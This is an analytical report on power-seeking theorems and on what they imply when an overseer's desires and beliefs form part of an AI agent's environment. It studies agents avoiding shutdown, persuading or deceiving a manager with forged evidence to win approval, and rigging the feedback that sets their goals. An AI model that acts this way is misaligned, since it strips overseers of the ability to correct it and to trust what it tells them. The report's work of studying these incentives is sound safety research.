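# What power-seeking theorems imply when human desires and beliefs are part of the environment

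## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that pursue goals in a known environment. They prove that, in certain environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. An agent's environment may include a person who can correct it or switch it off, and that person's desires and beliefs are then part of the environment too. Do most goals also make it optimal to gain control over those desires and beliefs?

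The theorems grew out of an informal argument known as instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 proposed that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador answered that proponents were projecting human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned part of this dispute into the provable question of how many possible goals make a given action the best one in a given environment. Most later power-seeking theorems build on their model, as Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

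### States, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of choice over time. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. Turner and colleagues start from an MDP without rewards so that they can vary the goal while keeping the environment fixed.

Their running example has eight states. The agent begins at Start, where it can switch itself off or walk into one of two rooms.

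| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | Off, left hall, right hall |
| Off | Off |
| Left hall | P, Q |
| P | P, Q |
| Q | P |
| Right hall | X, Y |
| X | X, Y |
| Y | X, Y |

Off is a terminal state, so every action there leads back to Off. The agent can't leave either room. In the right room, it can stay in X or Y forever. In the left room, it can stay in P forever, but from Q it has to go back to P.

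A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. At every time step, the agent receives the reward of the state it occupies. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. Its value is the expected discounted total of rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

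Suppose Off carries a reward of 0.3, X a reward of 1 and every other state 0. Switching off at once earns 0.3(γ + γ² + …) = 0.3γ/(1 − γ). Walking right and settling in X earns γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ), because the agent spends a step in the hall first. The second sum is larger exactly when γ exceeds 0.3, so an agent with this goal switches itself off if it is impatient (γ < 0.3) and walks right if it is more patient.

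For a given reward function, the value of a policy depends only on how often, after discounting, the agent visits each state. Turner and colleagues call the list of these discounted counts a visit distribution. For the policy that settles in X, the list has 1 for Start, γ for the right hall, γ²/(1 − γ) for X and 0 elsewhere. The policy's value is the sum of each count times the reward of its state. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore contains all the agent's options there, whatever its goal. Some options are dominated, meaning that no reward function makes them uniquely best, and the proofs can ignore them. Alternating between X and Y forever is dominated, because staying in the better of the two does at least as well.

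### POWER

One common philosophical account treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value at a state measures how well the agent can achieve one goal from there, so an average of optimal values over many goals is a natural measure of power. Turner and colleagues adjust this average in two ways and write the result in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

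Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution D, V(s, γ) is the optimal value under R, and E is the average over draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control. The weights of all later steps sum to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front rescales that sum to 1. POWER is thus a weighted average of reward per step, and it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

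Suppose that under D each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At Off the agent collects R(Off) at every step, so its discounted total after the first step is R(Off) × γ/(1 − γ). POWER multiplies this by (1 − γ)/γ and takes the average, which gives 1/2. At X the agent can hold X or hold Y, so from the next step on it collects the larger of two rewards. The larger of two uniform draws is below x with probability x², so its density is 2x and its mean, the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, is 2/3. This is the POWER of X. If the agent had direct access to k states that it could hold, its POWER would be k/(k + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before. The POWER of P is between those of Off and X, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). It falls towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient, because an agent that prefers Q can be there only every other step.

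These figures assume that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. But it would be odd to call someone who buys a lottery ticket powerful just because some choice of numbers would win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER relative to the policies the agent knows. With five possible end states and uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random under every goal scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6.

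By definition, an action seeks more POWER than another if it leads on average to states with at least as much POWER. Such an action can still be less likely to be optimal. In one counterexample, moving north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and moving north-east to a state with POWER 2/3, yet moving north is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen because POWER depends on the mean of the optimal values across goals, and a few goals with large gains can raise that mean without making the action optimal for many goals.

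POWER also depends on D. If D puts all its probability on the goal "1 for Off, 0 for everything else", then Off has the highest POWER in the environment. To claim that Off offers less power than X, we need a way to compare goals without assuming a distribution over them.

### What "most goals" means

Turner and colleagues make the comparison by taking a reward function and reassigning its numbers to the states in every possible way. The resulting set of reward functions is called an orbit. A claim holds for most goals if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy its reverse. The same definition applies to distributions over reward functions, whose orbits come from the same reassignments. A distribution that treats all states alike, such as the uniform one used for the figures 1/2 and 2/3, is unchanged by these reassignments, so its orbit has only one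 member and a claim about most distributions holds for it outright.

In the theorems, "most" refers to a count of goals, which doesn't tell us how likely a real designer is to choose any of them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a similar symmetry between outcomes to represent ignorance of an agent's goals, while Thorstad objects that facts about shuffled versions of an agent's goals tell us little about the agent.

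The count comes out on one side because one set of options contains a copy of the other. A set contains a copy of another if exchanging certain pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. In the eight-state example, the swap exchanges the left hall with the right hall, P with X, and Q with Y. The left room offers four options: enter P and stay, enter P and alternate with Q, enter Q and then settle in P, or enter Q and alternate with P. The swap turns each of them into an option in the right room. The right room also has two more options: enter Y and stay, or enter X and then settle in Y. So the right room contains a copy of the left room, but the left room has too few options to contain a copy of the right.

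Suppose that some reward function makes left strictly better than right, and exchange the rewards along with the states. The best option on the right is now worth at least as much as the best option on the left was before, and the best option on the left is now worth at most what the best option on the right was before, so right is now strictly better. The exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so every orbit has at least as many members that make right better as members that make left better.

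The majority grows when several swaps are available. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on contact with a ghost. If the player goes left, the ghost kills them immediately. If they go right, they can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

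| Order | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goal | 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| First goal, ghost and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| First goal, ghost and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| Second goal | 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| Second goal, ghost and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| Second goal, ghost and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

Each goal that makes death optimal has two variants that make survival optimal, and no two of these goals share a variant. The player should therefore stay alive under four of the six goals. The argument depends on there being one outcome on the left and two on the right, not on what death is like.

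### Why most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown

Proposition 6.9, the first main result of Turner and colleagues, compares two actions, a and b, at a state s. If the options beginning with a contain a copy of the options beginning with b, two conclusions follow, each under its own additional condition.

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking b, then a leads on average to at least as much POWER as b, at every discount rate and for most distributions over bounded reward functions.
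- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking a or b at s, or an action with identical effects, then a is optimal with at least as high a probability as b, at every discount rate and for most distributions.

If action a also offers some undominated option outside the copy, the reverse claims fail at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. A distribution may put all its weight on one reward function, so the result covers single goals as well as uncertainty about goals. Going right and going left in the eight-state example meet all these conditions.

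Proposition 6.9 does not settle whether the agent should avoid Off. Switching off puts the agent in one state from the first step onwards, while every route into a room passes through a hall first, and no swap turns one path into the other. For example, the goal that assigns −1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight members. If the −1 falls on Off, going left is optimal and switching off is not. If it falls on the left hall or on P, switching off is optimal and going left is not. In the remaining five cases both are optimal. So at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown beats going left for two goals in this orbit and loses for one. Thorstad overlooks the step through the hall in concluding that going left beats shutdown for most goals at any discount rate.

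The shutdown result concerns very patient agents. As γ approaches 1, rewards that the agent collects in passing stop mattering, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step over an unlimited future. For given rewards, this average depends only on the agent's long-run pattern, meaning the share of time it eventually spends in each state. From Start there are six such patterns: all the time in Off, in P, in X or in Y, half in P and half in Q, or half in X and half in Y.

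Theorem 6.13 compares a large and a small set of long-run patterns available from the same state. It requires that the large set contain a copy of the small one, and that no state occurring in either set occur in any other undominated pattern available to the agent. Under these conditions, for most distributions over reward functions, the large set is at least as likely as the small one to contain a best pattern. Without the second condition, an undominated pattern outside both sets could share a state with one of them. Swapping rewards would then change that pattern's value too, and it might become better than the patterns in both sets.

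One corollary covers states in which an agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least two, then for any one of them, most goals make it average-optimal to end up somewhere else. If there is a third, the reverse claim fails. The corollary is only about where the agent ends up, so the agent may still pass through such a state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room on its way elsewhere. But an agent cannot leave Off, so one that is to end up in P, X or Y must never enter it. For most goals, then, an average-optimal agent avoids shutdown. The imbalance is much larger in Pac-Man, where a player who survives the next move can still reach thousands of long-run patterns.

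Theorem 6.13 describes where average-optimal agents tend to end up but not how they get there, since many first moves may lead to the same place. It does predict a first move at an irreversible fork, where two actions lead to two sets of long-run patterns with no state in common, and the first set contains a copy of the second. Most goals then make the action leading to the first set average-optimal, and that action also tends to seek more POWER. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be common wherever actions have irreversible effects. They also show that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether the optimality result similarly extends to high discount rates below 1.

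"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" goes beyond its theorems to conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents in the environment. It offers no proof, and says that it is not yet formally understood when seeking POWER disempowers others. The eight-state example contains no other agents.

### Agents that do not optimise

Agents can't find optimal policies in any complicated environment, so a theorem about optimal policies might have little to do with real agents. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision procedure that takes a goal parameter u, such as a list of utilities, and picks an outcome. Here f(A | u) denotes the probability that the procedure picks an outcome from the set A when its parameter is u.

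The procedure is retargetable from A to B if one fixed permutation reverses every choice in favour of A: whenever f(A | u) is greater than f(B | u), applying the permutation to u makes f(B | u) the greater. A stronger version involves n permutations instead of one. For each orbit, consider the members u with f(A | u) greater than f(B | u), and call them the A-members. The procedure is n-fold retargetable if there are n permutations such that:

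1. each of them turns every A-member into a parameter for which B is more probable than A;
2. the resulting parameters all belong to the set of parameters under consideration;
3. two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different A-members.

It follows that every orbit contains at least n times as many members that make B more probable as members that make A more probable. To see why, suppose m members of an orbit make A more probable. Each of the n permutations sends these to m distinct parameters, because a permutation never sends two parameters to the same place. By the first two conditions, the resulting parameters all lie in the orbit and in the set under consideration, and they make B more probable. By the third, the n groups do not overlap, so at least n × m members of the orbit make B more probable.

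In the Pac-Man example, A contains the ghost, B contains the cherry and the apple, and m and n are both 2, which gives the four goals out of six. In the eight-state example, the agent can stay forever in Off, P, X or Y. Three swaps each exchange Off with a different one of the other three states. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that avoiding Off is average-optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half.

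The count requires only a procedure whose choice follows the numbers when they move from one outcome to another, so the procedure need not be optimal. The table shows how several procedures treat the six Pac-Man goals.

| Procedure | Fruit more probable | Equal | Ghost more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
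| Pick with probability proportional to e raised to the utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The third rule, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes: with utilities 10, 5 and 0, it picks the best outcome 99.3 per cent of the time. The fourth is a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general theorem that covers the first five rows. Suppose the probability of choosing an option depends only on the expected utilities of the options available, and that B contains n copies of A, where the swaps involved leave the whole menu of options unchanged. Then, in every orbit, there are at least n times as many members for which B is more probable than A as members for which A is more probable than B. This holds because exchanging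 outcomes together with their utilities leaves the list of expected utilities unchanged, so a procedure that depends only on this list makes the same choice with the outcomes relabelled. The procedure in the last row is not retargetable, since no change of utilities affects how it chooses.

The random chooser ignores its goal and still satisfies the theorem, because two of the three outcomes are fruit. Saying that it "tends to seek power" means only that more outcomes are possible if it survives. Retargetability extends the same imbalance to agents that do respond to their goals, whether well or badly. Whether training procedures are retargetable in this sense is a separate question, which Turner and Tadepalli address partly by proof and partly by speculation.

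### The assumptions behind the proofs

Five assumptions do most of the work in these results, and each becomes doubtful once a person is part of the environment.

1. The dynamics are fixed. All the goals in an orbit face the same rule for what follows from each action, and the swap exchanges rewards while leaving that rule alone. If a person treats an agent differently depending on its goal, a change of goal changes the dynamics as well, and the comparison between the two sets of options may no longer go through.

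2. The agent observes the full state. A policy picks an action for each state, so the agent must know which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable, and Turner and Tadepalli do not see how to apply their theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. An agent has no direct view of anybody's beliefs.

3. The set of goals is closed under permutation. If a goal is under consideration, so are its shuffled versions, or at least those that the proof uses. Remove them, and the goals that make shutdown optimal may lose the counterparts that outnumber them.

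4. The copies are exact. A swap has to match options state by state, with the same discounted counts and, where chance plays a role, the same probabilities. Irregular randomness is enough to break the match, and Turner and colleagues leave sets that are only almost similar to future work.

5. The fork is irreversible. The theorems predict a particular action only where the agent cannot later cross from one branch to the other. Turner and colleagues show how much this matters for POWER: if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). For a patient agent that difference is close to zero, so a change that the agent can make and undo at will brings it almost no POWER.

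## How can a person's desires and beliefs be written into an environment's state?

In the eight-state example, each state is a place where the agent can be. But a state can include any fact that affects what happens next, and what a person wants or believes often does.

For example, an AI assistant might draw up plans for an office, with a manager who must approve each plan before the assistant can carry it out. The manager is the assistant's overseer, the person who can permit, correct or shut down the agent. The assistant has proposed a move to cheaper software. The world part of the state, w, records the relevant facts outside the manager's head, which are the plan's stage (waiting, approved or refused) and whether the software is in fact reliable. The attitude state, θ, records the manager's desires and beliefs. She cares most either about cutting costs or about avoiding disruption, and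 she believes either that the software is reliable or that it is not. The full state is the pair (w, θ). There are six possible values of w and four of θ, so the environment has 24 states.

An MDP's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action, so the current state must include everything from the manager's past that still affects her response. If she stops approving plans after two missed deadlines, the state must record either the number of missed deadlines or the distrust they caused.

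### A joint rule for world and mind

The dynamics now have to give the probability of each new pair, P(w′, θ′ | w, θ, a), where a is the agent's action and the primes mark the next time step. By the ordinary rules of probability, this splits into two factors:

P(w′, θ′ | w, θ, a) = P(w′ | w, θ, a) × P(θ′ | w, θ, a, w′)

The factor for w′ includes the manager's effect on the world, since she may approve a plan under one attitude but not under another. If she had no say over the plan, this factor would not depend on θ. The factor for θ′ includes the effects of events and the assistant on the manager. If nothing could change her mind, θ′ would always equal θ.

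*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses a joint rule of this kind, with separate variables for preferences and beliefs. It adds a variable, set by designers and institutions, for how the system presents information and frames options. In the office, this might be a requirement that every plan come with an independent cost estimate. An MDP has only one decision-maker, so such requirements have to be a fixed part of its dynamics.

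Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also attach a reward function to each attitude. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) consists of:

- a set S of states of the external world;
- a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which covers changes in the world and in the person together;
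- for every θ in Θ, a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the person's evaluation, when in θ, of a step from s to s′ by action a.

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person can also evaluate events that are not happening now. For example, on Monday the manager can have a view about what the assistant should do on Friday, even if her view will have changed by then.

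Carroll and colleagues define θ this broadly because methods for learning what people want pick up passing temptations and biases along with lasting preferences. Someone who declines a second breakfast has hardly changed their tastes. They doubt that such cases should count as changes of reward, but they let the boundary depend on what the best available learning method can distinguish. The state may need to include still more if it is to be used to predict what an overseer will permit. For example, fatigue might lead the manager to approve plans without reading them, but not change how she would rate them if she did.

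### Desires and beliefs

Suppose that the manager's chance of approving the plan depends on her attitude as follows (own illustration).

| What she cares about most | What she believes about the software | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting costs | Reliable | 0.9 |
| Cutting costs | Unreliable | 0.3 |
| Avoiding disruption | Reliable | 0.5 |
| Avoiding disruption | Unreliable | 0.1 |

She starts in the last row. If the assistant submits the plan at once, the chance of approval is 0.1. If it first sends her the results of a trial, they convince her with probability 0.6 that the software is reliable, and the chance of approval rises to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. If it instead emphasizes the budget, cutting costs becomes her main concern with probability 0.5, and the chance of approval is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. If it does both, and the two effects are independent, the chance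 is 0.5. So the assistant can make approval more likely by changing either what she wants or what she believes.

Unlike a preference for cutting costs, her belief can be true or false. The world part records whether the software is reliable, and her belief matches that record in exactly half of the 24 states. But the chance of approval depends only on what she believes, so if the software is unreliable, forged trial results that are as persuasive as honest ones also raise the chance to 0.34. An assistant whose only goal is to get the plan approved has no reason to prefer honest evidence. It would have one only if its reward depended on whether her belief is true, or on something else that the forgery affects.

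In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that training a system on human feedback can lead to deception when the evaluator observes only part of the environment, because she may not notice that the system is misleading her. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling the evaluator's beliefs, so that a developer could work out what she values even when her feedback is based on mistakes.

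In practice, desires and beliefs are hard to separate. The manager may want to avoid disruption only because she believes it would cost her a client, and if she stopped believing that, she would drop the desire too. Carroll and colleagues favour modelling beliefs separately where possible, but point out that this still requires a value judgement. A designer might decide, for instance, to score outcomes as the person would if her beliefs were correct.

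### Three roles for the attitude state

The attitude state may matter because it drives the overseer's behaviour, which in turn affects the environment's dynamics. *When not to help* (2025) models an assistant that can give or withhold advice. The state includes how engaged the person is and how far she follows advice, neither of which the assistant can observe. The reward depends only on whether her decision is correct, so her attitude affects it only through her decisions.

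The agent's reward may also depend on the attitude state θ, in which case the agent has a goal about minds. For example, an assistant might get a point for each day the manager is satisfied, or for each day she distrusts a rival product. A world-only goal, such as having the software installed, gives the same reward whatever the manager thinks.

Finally, the agent can learn its goal from the overseer's attitudes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot must infer θ from what she does. θ never changes in this game, so the robot can learn her preferences but cannot change them.

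Real feedback offers no such guarantee. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) shows that an agent that pursues a goal while still learning it from a person can end up optimising the feedback itself. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent can push it towards a reward function that suits the agent, and uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Suppose the office will score the assistant on either speed or cost, whichever the manager names (own illustration). The assistant's plan is worth 8 points on speed and 3 on cost, and she is about to name cost. If the assistant first spends a day arguing for speed, she names speed instead, but the delay lowers the plan's worth to 7 on speed and 2 on cost. The assistant scores 7 instead of 3, although its work is now worse by both standards. It could not do this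 if it had to take its goal from a memo she wrote before it was switched on.

The power-seeking theorems use θ in the first of these ways, as part of the dynamics. Turner and colleagues hold the dynamics fixed, so the manager's chances of approving a plan are the same for every goal in the count. Rewards attach to full states, so the count also includes goals about minds. A reward function for the office assigns a number to each of the 24 states, and it is a world-only goal if states with the same world part always get the same number. Each goal is fixed before the agent acts, so the theorems do not cover an assistant that learns its goal from the manager unless the state also records what it has learned so far and the reward function specifies how to score it.

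### Delicate state

A designer who wants to protect the manager's attitude could try to reward the assistant for leaving it in good order, but would then have to define "good order". Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the state delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate action). They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example.

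Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to write one down.
- A ranking may exist, but designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
- Designers may be unable to enforce the reward, because an agent that alters the mechanism that penalises it can escape the penalty.
- The law may forbid the reward, as it might if the state were the market price of an asset.
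- Designers may want to keep roles apart, much as a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

It is not obvious whether it is better for the manager to care about costs or about disruption. And if the manager penalises the assistant for manipulation, an assistant that wins her over completely may escape the penalty.

Leaving θ out of the reward function does not protect it, because an assistant with the world-only goal of installing the software still needs approval, which depends on θ. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose a training objective that ignores any benefit that reaches the agent through the delicate state. This is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that an agent with no motive to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the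 right places but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suspect that political beliefs are relatively stable in this sense, but they consider proving stability an open problem.

### What the model leaves out

This model treats the manager as a mechanism with a fixed probability of approving the plan for each state and action. Her desires are settings that change that probability. The model cannot represent a manager who chooses her response by considering what the assistant will do next.

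Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the person as a decision-maker instead. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot that has watched her then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 more, and to one of each by making 50 of each. Two paperclips then lead to a total value of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, and one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. If θ is 0.52, the totals are 47.84 and 51, so she should make one of each to teach the robot, even though two paperclips would be worth slightly more on their own. A person modeled with fixed response probabilities might happen to behave like this, but the model would not explain why, or predict how she would adapt to a different robot. Modeling an overseer who reasons about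 what an agent is after with fixed probabilities has the same limitation.

The assistant also cannot see θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot in their game can act optimally if it tracks the world state and its own probability distribution over θ. The office's state could likewise include the assistant's probabilities for the manager's possible attitudes instead of the manager's actual attitude. The assistant would then know which state it was in. But there are infinitely many probability distributions over even two attitudes, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues cover only finite MDPs.

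The state and dynamics also do not mark the manager's goals as the ones the assistant ought to serve, though she is supposed to be in charge. Carroll and colleagues argue that a single reward function over full states cannot fix this, even one that takes her current attitude into account. Suppose that on Monday the manager wants to avoid disruption and rates the software move at −2. The assistant talks about the budget all week, and by Friday she rates the same move at +3 (own illustration). The reward function must assign the move one number. If it uses her attitude at the time of the move, that number is +3, and the assistant has gained by persuading her. But this favours her Friday attitude over her Monday one, and on Monday she might have called the result manipulation. Adding θ to the state does not make this choice, which remains open until the reward function is specified.

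Carroll and colleagues also prove that once designers have chosen a score for every possible history, an ordinary MDP can represent those scores. The state records the history so far, and the agent receives the whole score at the end. Designers must still choose the scores, and the mathematical structure may not contain enough information to do so, since exposing a man to conspiracy theories and nudging a tired woman to exercise can be modeled with identical states, dynamics and rewards.

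Even in a complete DR-MDP, no R_θ evaluates the change from one attitude to another, though the manager might care about that change. Each R_θ evaluates only what the assistant does and what happens in the world. She can object to the assistant's talk about the budget, but she has no direct way to object to the change in her own priorities. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes too.

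The power-seeking theorems hold regardless of whose evaluation matters, because they count goals without ranking them. A reward function that matches the manager's wishes on Monday has the same weight as one that matches her wishes on Friday, or one that she would always reject.

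## What do the theorems predict when an agent can change its overseer's attitude?

A small model, devised for this report along with its variants, can answer this question. The office assistant is about to carry out one of five projects, A to E, and the result will be permanent. Project A renews the current software, and the other four replace it. The manager wants to avoid disruption, so she permits only A. The assistant meets her once before she settles the budget. It can leave her attitude alone or persuade her to care more about costs, in which case she permits all five projects. After the meeting, her attitude can no longer change. She can refuse a project, but she cannot rewrite the assistant's policy.

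| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Meeting | Left alone, Won over |
| Left alone | A |
| Won over | A, B, C, D, E |
| Any finished project | The same project |

Suppose the assistant has a world-only goal that rewards the finished projects with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order and gives 0 to the earlier states. In 24 of the 120 possible orders, A has the highest reward, so the assistant ends up with A whatever it does at the meeting, and its two choices tie. In the other 96, it gets a better project by winning her over. Changing her attitude is therefore strictly better for 4/5 of the orbit and a tie for the other 1/5. The same fractions hold for any five distinct rewards.

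Winning the manager over is never worse for the assistant, because she still permits A afterward. Tarsney proves more generally that if one branch offers all of another branch's options and more, no goal makes the smaller branch better, and a randomly drawn goal is strictly more likely to lead an agent into the larger one.

Ties are more common when a goal gives several projects the same reward. If a goal gives 0 to one project and 1 to the other four, influence is worthwhile only if A is the project that gets 0, which is true of one of the five goals in the orbit. Under the other four, having influence and not having it are equally good. These four don't count against the tendency, because "most goals" refers only to goals that favor one option over the other.

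A goal may also depend on the manager's attitude. For example, the assistant might value project A more if she still wants to avoid disruption when it is finished. There are then six final outcomes: A with her attitude unchanged, and each of the five projects with her attitude changed. If the six rewards are distinct, leaving her attitude alone is strictly better in the 1/6 of the orbit where the unchanged outcome has the highest reward, and changing it is strictly better in the other 5/6.

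POWER is also higher at Won over than at Left alone. With independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, and no discounting, the POWER of Left alone is the average reward of a single project, 1/2. The POWER of Won over is the average of the largest of five rewards, 5/6. This is also the share of goals that favour influence when there are six outcomes. The two are equal because a sixth uniform reward falls below any given number x between 0 and 1 with probability x, so the chance that it falls below the largest of the other five is the average of that largest reward.

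### Checking the conditions

Theorem 6.13 of Turner and colleagues compares two sets of long-run patterns. In the office, each pattern consists of keeping one finished project forever.

| Condition | World-only goals | Goals that may depend on her attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | A | A, attitude unchanged |
| Larger set | B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E, attitude changed |
| Both sets are available from the meeting | Yes | Yes |
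| A swap turns the smaller set into part of the larger | Swap A with B | Swap A unchanged with A changed |
| No state in either set occurs in another undominated pattern | Yes, as there are no other patterns | Yes, as there are no other patterns |
| The larger set has an undominated pattern outside the copy, so the reverse claim fails | C, D and E | B, C, D and E, attitude changed |

Each leftover pattern in the last row is undominated because a goal that rewards only that outcome makes it uniquely best.

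For world-only goals, the swaps have to exchange whole projects. Swapping the rewards of just two of the six detailed outcomes would usually give project A different rewards under her old and new attitudes, so the result would no longer be a world-only goal. Counting over five projects avoids this problem.

Theorem 6.13 guarantees only that the larger set does at least as well as the smaller one in each orbit. The direct count above gives the exact fractions, and Turner and Tadepalli's multiple-swap theorem gives matching lower bounds. Four swaps, each exchanging A with a different one of the other projects, give at least four goals on one side for every goal on the other. When her attitude counts as part of the outcome, there are five swaps and the ratio is at least five to one.

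These results concern where the assistant ends up, but they also determine what it does at the meeting, because it can reach B, C, D and E only by winning the manager over. In this model, the tendency does not depend on the assistant's patience. Both choices at the meeting lead to a project after exactly one intermediate step, so swapping Left alone with Won over makes the options match at every discount rate, and Proposition 6.9 also applies.

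Most goals can favour influence even when the average gain from it is small. Suppose persuasion works with probability p and does no harm when it fails. With world-only goals and distinct rewards, influence is strictly better for 4/5 of the orbit for any p above 0. But the assistant's average gain under uniform rewards is only p/3. At p = 0.01, a penalty of one hundredth of the reward range would outweigh that gain. If a failed attempt can make the manager hostile, the 4/5 share may also change.

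### When her attitude blocks less

The assistant gains from influence only because the manager refuses some projects. The next table varies how many she permits from the start, but she still permits all five once won over. All rewards are distinct, and the POWER of Won over is always 5/6.

| Projects permitted from the start | World-only goals that strictly favour influence | Goals that strictly favour influence if her attitude may count | POWER of Left alone |
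|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 5/7 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 5/9 | 4/5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The remaining world-only goals are indifferent, while the remaining goals in the third column strictly favour leaving her alone. The tendency disappears in the last row, where her attitude blocks nothing. Every world-only goal is indifferent there, and the goals that can depend on her attitude split evenly. Each branch contains a copy of the other, so the theorem applies equally in both directions.

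Most goals can also favour leaving her attitude unchanged. Suppose she permits all five projects at first, and the only change the assistant can bring about would make her permit just A. Then 4/5 of each orbit of world-only goals with distinct rewards strictly favour saying nothing. The tendency is therefore towards whichever attitude leaves more projects open.

A change of attitude may also close one option while opening others. Suppose the manager, once she cares about costs, permits B, C, D and E but refuses A as too expensive. Influence is still better for 4/5 of the orbit but is now strictly worse for the other 1/5, because an assistant that wants A can no longer get it.

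An overseer's attitude often changes the chances of outcomes without ruling any out, and in those cases the count may give no answer. A construction in Tarsney's paper also applies to the office example. Suppose the assistant can get the manager to adopt either of two attitudes. Under the first, she lets it veto one of the five projects and picks at random among the other four. Under the second, she lets it name a favourite, which she picks with probability 3/7, and she picks each of the others with probability 1/7.

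If only one project is bad (reward 0, the others 1), the veto guarantees a reward of 1, while naming a favourite gives an expected reward of 6/7. If only one project is good (reward 1, the others 0), the expected reward is 1/4 with the veto and 3/7 with naming a favourite. The veto is therefore better for all five goals in the first orbit, and naming a favourite is better for all five in the second, so neither attitude is better for most goals in every orbit. Tarsney uses a pair of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

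### Holding influence and using it

In the original model, the assistant has only one chance to change the manager's attitude. Suppose instead that it can talk to her whenever it likes until it starts a project, and that one conversation always switches her from either attitude to the other. The assistant can then move between Left alone and Won over in one step with certainty, so Turner and colleagues' Proposition 5.5 limits how much the POWER of the two states can differ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, compared with 1/3 when there was only one meeting.

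The proof uses the fact that an agent in the state with less POWER can move to the other state in one step and then do whatever it would have done there. That extra step has a weight of 1 − γ in the POWER average, so it lowers the average by at most the full range of rewards times 1 − γ.

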